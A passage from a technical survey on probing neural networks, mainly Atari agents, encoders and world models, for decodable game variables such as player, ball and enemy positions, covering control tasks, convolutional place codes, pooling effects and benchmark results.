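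A probe might also assemble the answer from facts the network has merely copied from its input. To test for this, Sobotka and colleagues gave a linear predictor the observable features, which were the moves and payoffs of all earlier rounds, the table of possible payoffs and the round number. The predictor did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often an opponent chose each move, which takes little more than counting. It did no better than chance at predicting the game's equilibrium strategies, which are not a weighted sum of the payoffs. The probe did well on these, so the model had done some of the calculation.

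The same control would work for aim in Space Invaders. The miss distance includes the enemy's speed multiplied by its height above the cannon, and a linear predictor given speed and height separately cannot multiply them. If a linear probe on the activations predicts the miss distance clearly better than this predictor, the network has probably computed something close to the product.

When labels are shuffled to create a control, the unit of shuffling matters. In Space Invaders the enemies descend as the player works through a screen, so a probe could predict their height moderately well from anything that reveals how much time has passed. Shuffling individual frames destroys the link between height and time, and the control score drops to the level of guessing. The researcher would then conclude that the network represents height when it might represent only time. Swapping labels between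 whole episodes avoids this mistake because each label keeps its place in time.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this kind of shuffle for networks that process sequences of symbols. On a bracket-matching task, the real probes were right 100% of the time, compared with about 24% for the control probes, which is the accuracy possible from position in the sequence alone.

### Control tasks and the meanings of "selectivity"

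Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and adjective, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

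| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear probe by a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and by over 21 points on the random one. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes anything the linear probe missed. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task, so most of its capacity was unnecessary there.

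In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which gives a probe a shortcut. Small differences in score between the layers of a game-playing network could have a similar cause.

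*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation contains no information about the random labels. A representation that identifies each word contains what is needed to look up that word's label, so a high control score doesn't necessarily reflect the probe alone. One probing method tested in the paper scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite.

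The method is also hard to transfer to games, because game frames have no obvious equivalent of a word. If a researcher randomly renumbered the cannon positions, giving each a different number, a 256-way classifier would score just as well as before, since only the names of its categories would change. A random label for each combination of cannon position and enemy height would be a more useful test, because a linear probe could not learn most such labelings from the two coordinates, but a large nonlinear probe could memorise them.

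Later papers use the word "selectivity" for several different quantities, so their figures are not comparable:

- *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the control simply as random labels on inputs, without requiring that every appearance of the same word share a label.
- *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual test one fixed random answer out of four.
- *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) subtracts scores on a ranking measure instead of accuracies. It uses two controls, one for whether a probe only detects where in a chain of reasoning a state comes from and one for whether it only predicts the usual success rate at that point.
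- *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses the term for a probe's insensitivity to a named *nuisance*, a different variable that happens to be correlated with the target.

The last meaning is the most relevant to skilled play, in which variables such as the heights of Pong's paddle and ball are correlated. Shuffled labels and random control tasks would not reveal that a paddle probe is responding to the ball, because the correlation is real and also holds in the test episodes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* recommends naming plausible nuisances in advance and, where possible, changing only the nuisance to see whether the probe's prediction changes. In Pong, a researcher could move the ball in the emulator, leave the paddle where it is and run the network on the new picture. If the predicted paddle height follows the ball, even a probe with a high R² has not isolated the paddle's position.

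## How convolutional layers carry position

A linear probe that can read the cannon's column from raw pixels can often read it from a convolutional layer too, because the layer keeps the layout of the screen. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a *feature map*, with one unit for each place where the filter fits. A filter that matches the cannon's shape produces a high activation in the unit that covers the cannon and low activations elsewhere. When the cannon moves, the high activation moves to a different unit. This is a *place code*, in which the cannon's position determines which unit is active, not how active it is.

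### Reading a column from eight units

Suppose one row of a feature map has eight units, and the activation a_j of unit j is 1 if the player is in column j and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can give each unit its own column number as a weight. The output is then

Σ j × a_j = 1a₁ + 2a₂ + … + 8a₈

The filter already detects the player, so the probe only has to weight each unit by its column number. Every term in the probe's sum is zero except the one for the player's column, so the sum equals that column's number. A second probe that uses row numbers gives the vertical position.

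| What the row contains | Activations, columns 1 to 8 | Weighted sum | Sum divided by total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player in column 5 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Player in column 5, identical sprite in column 2 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Half-hidden player in column 5 | 0 0 0 0 0.8 0 0 0 | 4 | 5 |
| No player | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | Undefined |

With a second identical sprite, the sum is 7, which a single player in column 7 or two sprites in columns 3 and 4 would also give. Dividing the sum by the total activation gives 3.5, where there is no sprite. The division does help with the half-hidden player, but a linear probe cannot divide one sum of activations by another.

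This is why the position of one player is easy to decode and the positions of many identical enemies are hard. The value 3.5 is the average position of the two sprites. An average is useful for a formation that moves as a block, but it becomes misleading once the player starts destroying ships. If three ships stand in rows 2, 3 and 4, destroying the one in row 4 changes their average row from 3 to 2.5, although no ship has moved.

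The feature map shows where every enemy is. Separate yes-or-no probes for each column could detect that columns 2 and 5 are occupied, but not which enemy is in which column, because the enemies look the same. If a game's memory numbers its enemies and two of them swap places, the labels change but the picture doesn't, so no decoder that works from the picture alone can be right both times.

### Filters that nobody trained

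The readout does not require a filter that matches the cannon. An untrained filter has random weights, so it responds to the cannon with an arbitrary pattern spread over several units. When the cannon moves by one column, the whole pattern moves with it. Let p be the cannon's column and r_k the response k columns to its right. The weighted sum is then

Σ (p + k) × r_k = S × p + M

where S is the sum of the responses r_k and M is the sum of k × r_k. Neither depends on where the cannon is. Suppose the responses are 0.4 one column to the left of the cannon, 1.0 at the cannon and 0.6 one column to the right. Then S = 2 and M = 0.2. With the cannon in column 5, the weighted sum is 4 × 0.4 + 5 × 1.0 + 6 × 0.6 = 10.2. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 2 gives 5, and a linear probe can include both steps in its weights and constant.

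The derivation fails if S is zero, if the edge of the screen cuts off the pattern, or if other moving objects activate the same filter. A layer with dozens of random filters gives the probe many chances to find a usable combination, which helps explain the untrained networks' scores on Anand and colleagues' benchmark.

Random filters can even support good play. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) gave agents DQN's three convolutional layers with random, frozen weights and trained only the layers above them. Two of three Pong agents trained with the same settings won by more than 18 points on average, and the third won by 14. Among three comparable agents with trained filters, two won by more than 20 and the third by 14. The random filters must therefore have preserved much of the information about the ball that good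 play requires.

### Coarse grids and small bullets

Real feature maps are coarser than the screen. DQN's three convolutional layers have strides of 4, 2 and 1, so neighbouring units in the third layer are 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 input pixels apart. That is about 15 pixels across and 20 down on the original Atari screen. A probe based only on which unit is most active could not place the cannon more precisely than this.

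Because the patches of neighboring units overlap, a probe can read position more finely than the 8-pixel step between units. Each third-layer unit depends on a patch of 36 by 36 input pixels, so a small object away from the edges falls within the patches of four or five units along each axis. If a sprite halfway between columns 5 and 6 activates both units at 0.5, the sum of the column numbers weighted by activation is 5.5. Different filters may also respond to different positions within one 8-pixel step. But moving a sprite by a single pixel changes the pattern of activations instead of just shifting it, so the probe has to learn more than column numbers.

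This coarseness affects bullets most. Suppose a bullet covers 2 of the 64 pixels in a first-layer filter's patch. A filter that averages brightness responds to it only 1/32 as strongly as to a fully bright patch. If the unit has a negative bias, the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, can erase such a small response. A filter tuned to small bright dots would respond much more strongly, but training produces one only if bullets affect reward enough.

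### How the dense layer mixes positions

A dense unit takes in all the last feature maps, so it can compute the weighted sum of column numbers itself, in which case the strength of its activation encodes the position. Training on reward does not require this, though. A Pong network might compute only the gap between ball and paddle, for example with a unit whose activation is

max(0, ball's row − paddle's row)

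The activation is 2 when the ball is in row 6 and the paddle is in row 4. It is also 2 when the ball is in row 5 and the paddle is in row 3, so this unit alone is not enough to determine either position.

A linear probe can recover positions that a layer has mixed together, as long as the layer contains enough different combinations of them. For example, if one unit computes the ball's row minus another object's row and a second unit computes their sum, activations of 2 and 10 add up to 12, and half of that is the ball's row, 6.

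The number of active units limits how many combinations there are. Norton's first dense layer had 64 units. All 64 were active in the three agents with trained filters, but only 5, 7 and 11 were active in the three with random filters. The agent with 5 active units was the one that won by only 14 points. Norton estimates that Pong's state has about five variables, so a linear probe on five active units could recover all of them only if the units carried almost nothing else. With three agents of each kind, Norton calls the link between active units and score suggestive.

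### What averaging removes

Some networks place *global average pooling* between the convolutional and dense layers. It replaces each feature map with one number, the average of all its activations:

g = (1 / HW) Σ F_ij

where F_ij is the activation in row i and column j of a map with H rows and W columns. In the eight-column example, the average is 1/8 with the player in column 5 and 1/8 with the player in column 2. No probe can tell the two cases apart from this number. Two identical sprites give 2/8, so the average preserves how many sprites there are while losing where they are. Taking the maximum of the map instead gives 1 in all three cases, which loses the count as well.

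Pooling over smaller regions keeps some information about position. If the network averages columns 1 to 4 and columns 5 to 8 separately, a player in column 5 produces averages of 0 and 1/4. A probe can then decode which half of the row the player is in.

### Layers built to output coordinates

Robotics researchers developed a layer that computes the position directly. Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, used it in a network that compressed camera images into a short list of points, from which a robot learned to move objects. The layer, called a *spatial softmax*, had already appeared in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015). It turns each feature map into a set of shares that add up to 1, then computes the average position weighted by those shares:

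s_ij = exp(a_ij / α) / Σ exp(a_i'j' / α)

position = (Σ i × s_ij, Σ j × s_ij)

The first formula sums over the whole map. The number α, which Finn and colleagues let the network learn, controls how sharply the shares concentrate on the most active unit. With the player in column 5 of the eight-column row, α = 1 gives a position of 4.59, because the seven inactive units still receive a share and pull the result towards the middle. With α = 0.1, the result is 5.00.

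In one test, a robot had to push a Lego block to a target. It left the block 0.9 cm away on average when its controller used the spatial softmax, and 4.6 cm away when its controller had no vision. A more conventional network that used max pooling reconstructed the camera images more accurately, but its compressed representation was evidently harder to use for control, because controllers trained on it became unstable.

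The spatial softmax has the same weakness as the eight-column average. Two identical sprites in columns 2 and 5 give 3.5 when α is small, and an empty row gives 4.5, the middle of the row. Finn and colleagues acknowledged that a layer that outputs exactly one point per map works poorly when objects are hidden or repeated. For hidden objects, their partial solution was to trust a point only when at least 95% of the shares lay around it.

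*Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) divides a row of distance-sensor data into segments and computes one position in each. If the eight columns are split into two segments of four, the computed positions of the two sprites are 2 and 5, both correct. Two sprites in the same segment would still yield an average of their positions.

Results for spatial softmax in robots are mixed. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) compared pooling methods on the same convolutional network and concluded that spatial softmax helps the network preserve useful spatial cues. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) found that spatial softmax helped slightly in familiar scenes but performed poorly when the scene changed.

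Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018), in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, tested how well ordinary convolutional networks learn to convert between pixels and coordinates. A network with four convolutional layers followed by dense layers could locate a single white pixel to within half a pixel on average, but only when the test positions were scattered among the training positions. The same design failed completely on one quarter of the 64-by-64 image when that quarter was left out of training. The reverse task, marking the right pixel for given coordinates, was hard even with scattered test positions. The best ordinary network was right 86% of the time after more than an hour of training.

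Their solution, CoordConv, adds two extra maps to a layer's input, one containing each place's row number and one its column number. This lets a network turn a place code into a strength. Suppose the column numbers run from 1/8 to 8/8. A unit that computes

max(0, player + column − 1)

outputs 5/8 at the player's place in column 5, where the player's activation is 1, and 0 everywhere else. The position then survives even global average pooling, since the average is 5/64 for column 5 and 2/64 for column 2. CoordConv networks learned the coordinate-to-pixel task perfectly in 10 to 20 seconds and also succeeded in the quarter left out of training.

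Probes can fail in the same way as on the missing quarter. If the player never enters columns 7 and 8 in the training frames, nothing in the training data leads a ridge-regression probe to give those units any weight. The probe then misplaces a player who goes there, although the map shows the position clearly. A probe can thus score well by learning a separate entry for each place in its training set, and testing it on other places would reveal this.

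The difficulty that Liu and colleagues found matters less for playing games. Adding CoordConv to agents trained with A2C, a reinforcement-learning method, improved results in six of nine Atari games, barely changed them in two and slightly worsened them in one. With another method, Ape-X, they noticed no immediate difference.

### Position from the edges of the picture

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that absolute position can survive global pooling. In theory, pooling should remove it entirely, because shifting the picture only shifts the feature map. They trained a network with one 5-by-5 filter and global max pooling to tell whether the same image patch was in the top left or the bottom right of a picture, and it was always correct.

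The network used the edges of the picture, which many convolutional networks surround with zeros, called *zero padding*, so that each map stays as large as its input. In the eight-column row, a filter could copy each activation one column to the left. A player in column 5 would then appear in column 4, and the map's average would still be 1/8. A player in column 1 would be shifted off the map, so the average would be 0. A filter that shifts by two columns loses players in columns 1 and 2. With seven such filters, for shifts of one to seven columns, the number of non-zero averages plus one is the player's column. For a player in column 5, four averages are non-zero, and 4 + 1 = 5.

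Stacking layers extends these effects towards the middle of the picture. Kayhan and van Gemert added black borders to move the patches away from the edges. With a border of 128 pixels, ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, could still distinguish the two positions.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested whether position can survive pooling by being encoded in which filters respond, as in the seven-filter example. They placed small photographs on a grid and trained a network ending in global average pooling to name the square each photograph was in. It was 100% accurate on a 7-by-7 grid. When they randomly shuffled the pooled numbers before a final layer that named the square, accuracy was only 21.4%. Shuffling reduced accuracy at recognising objects much less, from 82.1% to 69.9%. Position therefore depended heavily on which filter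 produced which number.

That network had trained on positions, but networks trained for other purposes also pick up edge information. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze networks trained to recognise objects and fitted a small decoder to output a map that brightens steadily from left to right. With photographs as input, the rank correlation between the output and the correct map was 0.93 for a ResNet, compared with 0.01 for a decoder that had only the picture. The ResNet's correlation was 0.99 with an entirely black picture, which is the same everywhere, so the information had to come from the edges. Islam, Jia and Bruce traced it to zero padding. Their test shows that activations reveal a unit's position on the screen, which is different from revealing an object's position.

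Researchers disagree about whether networks without padding can encode position. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) concludes that they cannot. Kayhan and van Gemert argue that unpadded layers are the most open to edge effects, because a filter three columns wide covers the outermost column from only one place and a middle column from three. Their count shows that a network could exploit the edges, but not that ordinary training leads it to do so. The dispute matters little for DQN, which has no padding, because its dense layer has separate weights for each location.

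### Pooling in recent game-playing networks

In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) added global average pooling to Rainbow, a successor to DQN. Overall scores rose on a set of 20 Atari games that included Pong and Space Invaders, and on the full set of 60. Pooling also helped when they used DQN's original convolutional layers. These gains are surprising if averaging removes position, because an agent needs position to hit a ball. Sokar and Castro's explanation is that too many weights between the convolutional and dense layers make training difficult. In DQN, pooling would cut these weights from about 1.6 million to 64 × 512 = 32,768.

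Some position information must survive pooling for these agents to play. Edge effects could supply part of it. Filters in later layers also cover large patches of the screen, so one of them could respond to an arrangement, such as a ball level with a paddle, wherever it occurs. The average would still reflect whether the arrangement was present, so a probe on the pooled layer might decode the gap between ball and paddle better than either one's coordinate. Sokar and Castro did not test this, since they measured scores and training behaviour rather than probing for game variables.

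In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) tried pooling after a programming mistake removed most of the weights that followed an agent's convolutional layers and the agent still played well. With pooling, their largest network scored 17% higher on unseen levels of Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and had 35% fewer parameters. In the game Bigfish, they shifted all the characters against a fixed background and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. The changes were large without pooling and much smaller with global average pooling. An agent that averaged each map down to a 2-by-2 grid was more sensitive to shifts than the fully pooled one, as expected if the grid keeps some information about position.

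Pooling helped most in games where the player's character moves around the screen. In games where the view follows the character, a unit's position in the feature map already gives an object's offset from the player. In two such games, Coinrun and Ninja, the network without pooling did better early in training on the easy levels, but its advantage faded on the hard ones.

*Hadamax Encoding* (2025) uses max pooling for Atari instead of averaging, which it argues blurs the most important features. Sokar and Castro found that average pooling beat max pooling, but they reduced each map to a single number. The Hadamax network applies its last max pooling without shrinking the maps and passes every remaining place to the dense layer, so it keeps a place code that a probe can read.

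## Player and enemy positions in Atari networks

Researchers have decoded player and enemy positions from networks that process Atari screens, but the highest scores come from networks that do not play. Anand and colleagues trained *encoders*, networks that turn a frame into a short list of numbers, on frames from the 22 games in their benchmark. The encoders received no rewards and chose no actions. Their scores show how well a linear probe can read positions from a network built much like DQN, but not what a network learns from playing.

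### Encoders trained without reward

Every encoder used the convolutional network from the 2013 DQN paper, adapted to full-size frames, and ended in 256 activations. Only the training task differed. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) compresses a frame and reconstructs it. A pixel predictor generates the next frame. *Contrastive predictive coding* (CPC) trains an encoder to pick out a later moment of the same game from among decoys. Anand and colleagues' method, *Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax* (ST-DIM), also uses decoys but compares small patches of the screen.

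The table gives F1 scores on frames from random play. "Other sprites" covers enemies and large objects, and the Space Invaders column averages over that game's label categories.

| Encoder | Player position | Small objects | Other sprites | Space Invaders | All 22 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority guess) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Untrained | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
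| VAE | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Pixel predictor | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| CPC | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| ST-DIM | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Supervised on the labels | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Across all 22 games, ST-DIM closes 63% of the gap in score between the untrained and supervised encoders, compared with 47% in Space Invaders. The Space Invaders score combines the cannon's coordinate with other variables, such as the number of lives, and Anand and colleagues did not report a separate score for the coordinate.

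Every unsupervised encoder scored higher on the positions of other sprites than on the player's, while the supervised encoder did about equally well on both. This comparison is rough because some games contribute many more labels than others. Small objects were the hardest to locate. The untrained encoder barely beat always guessing the most common value for balls and missiles, which fits the weak response that a small bullet produces in a random filter.

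Only exact byte values count as correct, so the errors behind an F1 of 0.58 for the player's position could be as small as a pixel or two.

### Why some encoders learn the clock and ignore the boxers

ST-DIM and CPC are *contrastive* methods, which train an encoder by making it match things that belong together. In a simple version, the encoder processes one frame and a batch of candidates for the frame that comes next. A scoring function f rates each candidate, and training reduces

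loss = −log [ exp f(x_t, x_t+1) / Σ exp f(x_t, x*) ]

where x_t+1 is the true next frame and the sum runs over all the candidates x*, including the true one. Suppose there are three candidates, and the true one scores 3 while the others score 1 and 0. The true frame's share of the sum is then 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If all three score the same, the share is a third and the loss is 1.10.

The encoder can reduce this loss using anything that distinguishes the true next frame from the decoys. In Boxing, where two boxers fight in a ring seen from above, the screen shows the time left in the round. An encoder that reads only the clock can match frames almost perfectly, so it gains little by also encoding the boxers. Anand and colleagues published F1 scores for each variable in this game:

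| Boxing variable | VAE | Pixel predictor | CPC | ST-DIM on whole frames | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Player, horizontal | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Player, vertical | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Enemy, horizontal | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Enemy, vertical | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

CPC is a clear case, scoring 0.79 for the clock and 0.04 for the enemy's height. The full version of ST-DIM avoids most of this problem by matching patches, each covering about a sixteenth of the screen. It compares the representation of a whole frame with each patch of the next frame, and each patch with the patch at the same place one step later. The time on the clock is not enough to predict a patch in the middle of the ring, so the encoder has to represent the boxers as well.

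The pixel predictor did best on the enemy's height, at 0.42, and poorly on the clock. Its training penalises errors pixel by pixel, and the boxers cover many more pixels than the digits do. Leaving a small object out of the prediction therefore adds very little to the penalty. For example, a ball of 8 pixels takes up 0.02% of a 210-by-160 frame.

Training can also make positions harder to decode than they are in a random network. In one variant of ST-DIM, Anand and colleagues took the decoys from a different game, so the encoder only had to recognise which game a frame came from. Its average F1 was 0.26, compared with 0.44 for the untrained encoder. The VAE scored 0.01 in Freeway, where the untrained encoder scored 0.50. A low score for a trained network can therefore mean that its training task did not require it to keep the variable.

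Later methods improved the benchmark scores moderately. *State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas* (Meng, Goodwin and colleagues, 2023) extended ST-DIM with several output layers, each specialising in some of the frames. This method, DIM-UA, reached an average F1 of 0.75 on 19 of the games, compared with 0.72 for the original ST-DIM. It scored 0.62 in Space Invaders and 0.64 in Boxing. The comparison favours DIM-UA because it had 16,384 output units, while ST-DIM had 256. *Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations in State Representation Learning* (2024) still treats DIM-UA as the state of the art on this benchmark.

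### World models of Breakout and Pong

A *world model* is a network trained to predict the next frames of a game, so that an agent can practise in the predicted game instead of the real one. A world model has more need than an agent to represent every visible object, since it has to draw them all. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong.

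IRIS compresses a 64-by-64 frame into a 4-by-4 grid of codes, each chosen from a learned list of 512. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then predicts the next codes. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a predicted frame remains.

Zhang collected 10,000 frames per game and took the labels from AtariARI. For each layer, Zhang fitted a ridge-regression probe and a small nonlinear network. Zhang scored each with five-fold cross-validation, training it on four fifths of the frames and testing it on the remaining fifth, until every fifth had been the test set. The table shows R² for Breakout, using the best layer of each world model.

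| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
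| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

In Pong, linear probes predicted the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because its screen is simpler and has no bricks.

These numbers are easier to judge in pixels. If the Breakout ball spends equal time in each of the screen's 160 columns, its position has a standard deviation of about 46 pixels. An R² of 0.85 then corresponds to a typical error of 46 × √0.15, or about 18 pixels. The typical error is 8 pixels at 0.97 and about 1 pixel at the paddle's 0.9994. A linear probe on IRIS can therefore locate the Breakout ball roughly, but not precisely enough to determine reliably whether the paddle is about to hit it.

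Zhang does not explain why the ball's height is harder to decode than its horizontal position. Frames without a ball in play could contribute, because the memory byte still holds a number that cannot be inferred from the picture.

### Why raw pixels give the paddle but not the ball

A linear probe on the raw pixels predicts the paddle's position as well as a probe on the world models does, so the paddle scores can't be used to tell what the world models learned. Like the cannon in Space Invaders, the paddle keeps its shape and stays in the same rows, so its position is a weighted sum of pixels.

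The same method is less reliable for the ball, which moves over most of the screen, including the wall of bricks. When a brick disappears, its pixels stay at a different brightness until the wall is replaced. If the probe weights those pixels to locate the ball, the missing brick shifts every prediction during that time. A trained filter can avoid this by responding to the ball's shape and ignoring the bricks.

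The training data also contain few examples of the ball at each location. Each probe trained on about 8,000 frames, and a 64-by-64 picture has 4,096 pixels. If the ball filled one pixel and visited all of them equally often, it would appear at each pixel in about two training frames. The paddle covers several pixels and stays within a narrow strip, so it appears in each place in many frames.

Neither problem fully explains a score as low as −1.31, which is far worse than guessing the mean. Strongly negative scores suggest *overfitting*, in which a probe fits accidents of its training frames. For least squares without a penalty, a standard approximation for p random inputs that have nothing to do with the label, and n training frames, is

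R² on new frames ≈ −p / (n − p)

With 4,096 inputs and 8,000 frames, this gives −1.05. Zhang did use a penalty but fixed it at λ = 1 for every probe, which may have been too weak for the raw pixels. Choosing the penalty on validation frames would probably have raised the raw-pixel score to about 0 or higher.

Zhang's untrained model scored −1.14 even on the paddle, which is also puzzling because Anand and colleagues' untrained encoders did far better than guessing. Overfitting may again be responsible. It cannot explain the world models' high scores, because it lowers scores on new frames. But training probably contributed less than the gap between the world models and the controls suggests.

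Zhang also does not say whether the five parts of the data kept whole episodes together. If neighbouring frames fell into different parts, the positive scores would be somewhat too high as well.

### DQN compared with hand-labelled Pong

No published study appears to have fitted probes with memory labels to the original DQN, so the bet about that network has no direct test, even for the player's coordinate.

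The closest evidence comes from a neuroscience study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*. Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) scanned six people's brains while they played Pong, the driving game Enduro and Space Invaders for an hour and a half each. They then ran the recorded frames through DQNs trained on the same games and compared the networks' activations with the players' brain activity.

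For Pong, the researchers labelled six features by hand in each frame: the positions of the two paddles, the ball's two coordinates and its velocity in each direction. They then used *representational similarity analysis*, which tests whether frames with very different features also produce very different activations. They did not train a probe to predict the features.

The method starts by measuring the distance between every pair of frames, once using the features and once using a layer's activations. Suppose there are three frames, A, B and C:

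| Pair of frames | Distance in features | Rank | Distance in activations | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 9 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| A and C | 10 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

A and B are the most alike by both measures, but the order of the other two pairs differs. The rank correlation between the two columns of distances is 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

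In the Pong network, the rank correlation with the hand-labelled features was 0.53 for the third convolutional layer and 0.55 for the dense layer, but only 0.058 for the raw pixels. The first layer was very similar to the pixels, with a correlation of 0.9. Cross and colleagues conclude that the later layers reorganise the picture around the paddles and the ball.

This is good evidence that positions matter to how DQN arranges its Pong states, but it doesn't measure how precisely a probe could decode any one position. The six features are combined into a single distance, so a layer could score 0.55 by tracking the ball closely and one of the paddles badly. A low score wouldn't rule out decoding either. If 5 units in a layer gave an object's position exactly while 500 others responded to the background, the distances between frames would mostly reflect the background, but a linear probe could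 ignore those 500 units. The raw pixels, for example, contain every position despite their correlation of 0.058.

Cross and colleagues also examined each of the third layer's 64 filters separately. In Pong, the filters that best predicted the players' brain activity carried more information about the paddles and the ball's position and velocity. In Enduro, one of the most predictive filters responded to cars and the sides of the road, while one of the least predictive responded to the score display.

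The researchers did not label positions in Space Invaders, because the game has too many features to label by hand. The network's dense layer had almost no similarity to the pixels (a correlation of −0.16), whereas the first layer had a correlation of 0.91. So the network transforms the picture heavily, but these correlations don't show whether the dense layer still encodes the cannon's coordinate or the height of the enemies. The researchers also found that the number of invaders on the screen, which accounts for much of the variation in the pixels, has little effect on what human players do. A network trained to play has a similar reason to give that number little weight.

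A linear decoder could also use the DQN's hidden layers to predict whether a human player was moving left or right. It was right 84.3% of the time in Enduro, 75.0% in Pong and 67.9% in Space Invaders, compared with 50% for guessing. The layers must therefore contain information relevant to steering, but not necessarily exact coordinates.

DQN predicted brain activity better than every control in all but one participant. The controls included the players' movements, a linear compression of the pixels, a VAE and a DQN trained on a different game. They did not include a network with random weights, so the comparison cannot show how much of DQN's resemblance to brain activity came from training. The DQN trained on a different game partly substitutes for that control, because it had never learned the objects in the game it was shown.

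### Agents trained on reward can score below random networks

Anand and colleagues probed game-playing agents in an appendix to their benchmark paper. They trained a PPO agent on each game for 50 million steps, froze it and fitted linear probes to the 256 activations that feed its two outputs, the probability of each action and the estimated value of the state. All scores in this table come from frames that the PPO agents generated.

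| Game | Majority guess | Untrained network | PPO agent | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Breakout | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Boxing | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Tennis | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Average of 22 games | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The PPO agents scored below the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games, tied with it in Asteroids and beat it only in Tennis. This is the most direct evidence against the bet, because it suggests that training on reward can make game variables harder to decode.

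The agents' failure to learn some games explains only a little of this. Without the three games in which the agents scored no points, the averages are still 0.29 for the PPO agents and 0.37 for the untrained network.

In Pong, the probes scored only 0.09, even though an agent that wins its matches 21–0 must compute something that depends on the ball. The network may mainly represent the gap between ball and paddle. The probes also tested only the last hidden layer, where the network needs to keep only what affects its two outputs. The ball's position could be much easier to decode from the convolutional layers, or as an approximate number using ridge regression.

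Learning to estimate value may also do little to make a PPO agent track the ball. In an informal progress report, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues describe one of the PPO agents they trained on two-player Pong, whose value estimates stayed mostly even until the ball had passed it. Such an agent would have to learn to represent the ball's position almost entirely from choosing actions.

Anand and colleagues call their results preliminary and recommend testing other agents and training methods. Testing on frames from random play would also help. Allchin points out that the results of a probe fitted to an agent's own games depend both on how well the representation tracks the state and on how few states the agent visits, and therefore also probes the agents on random play. Anand and colleagues made a fair comparison by testing the PPO agents and the untrained network on the same frames, but they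 did not report how the PPO agents' representations scored on frames from random play.

### Why DQN might differ from PPO

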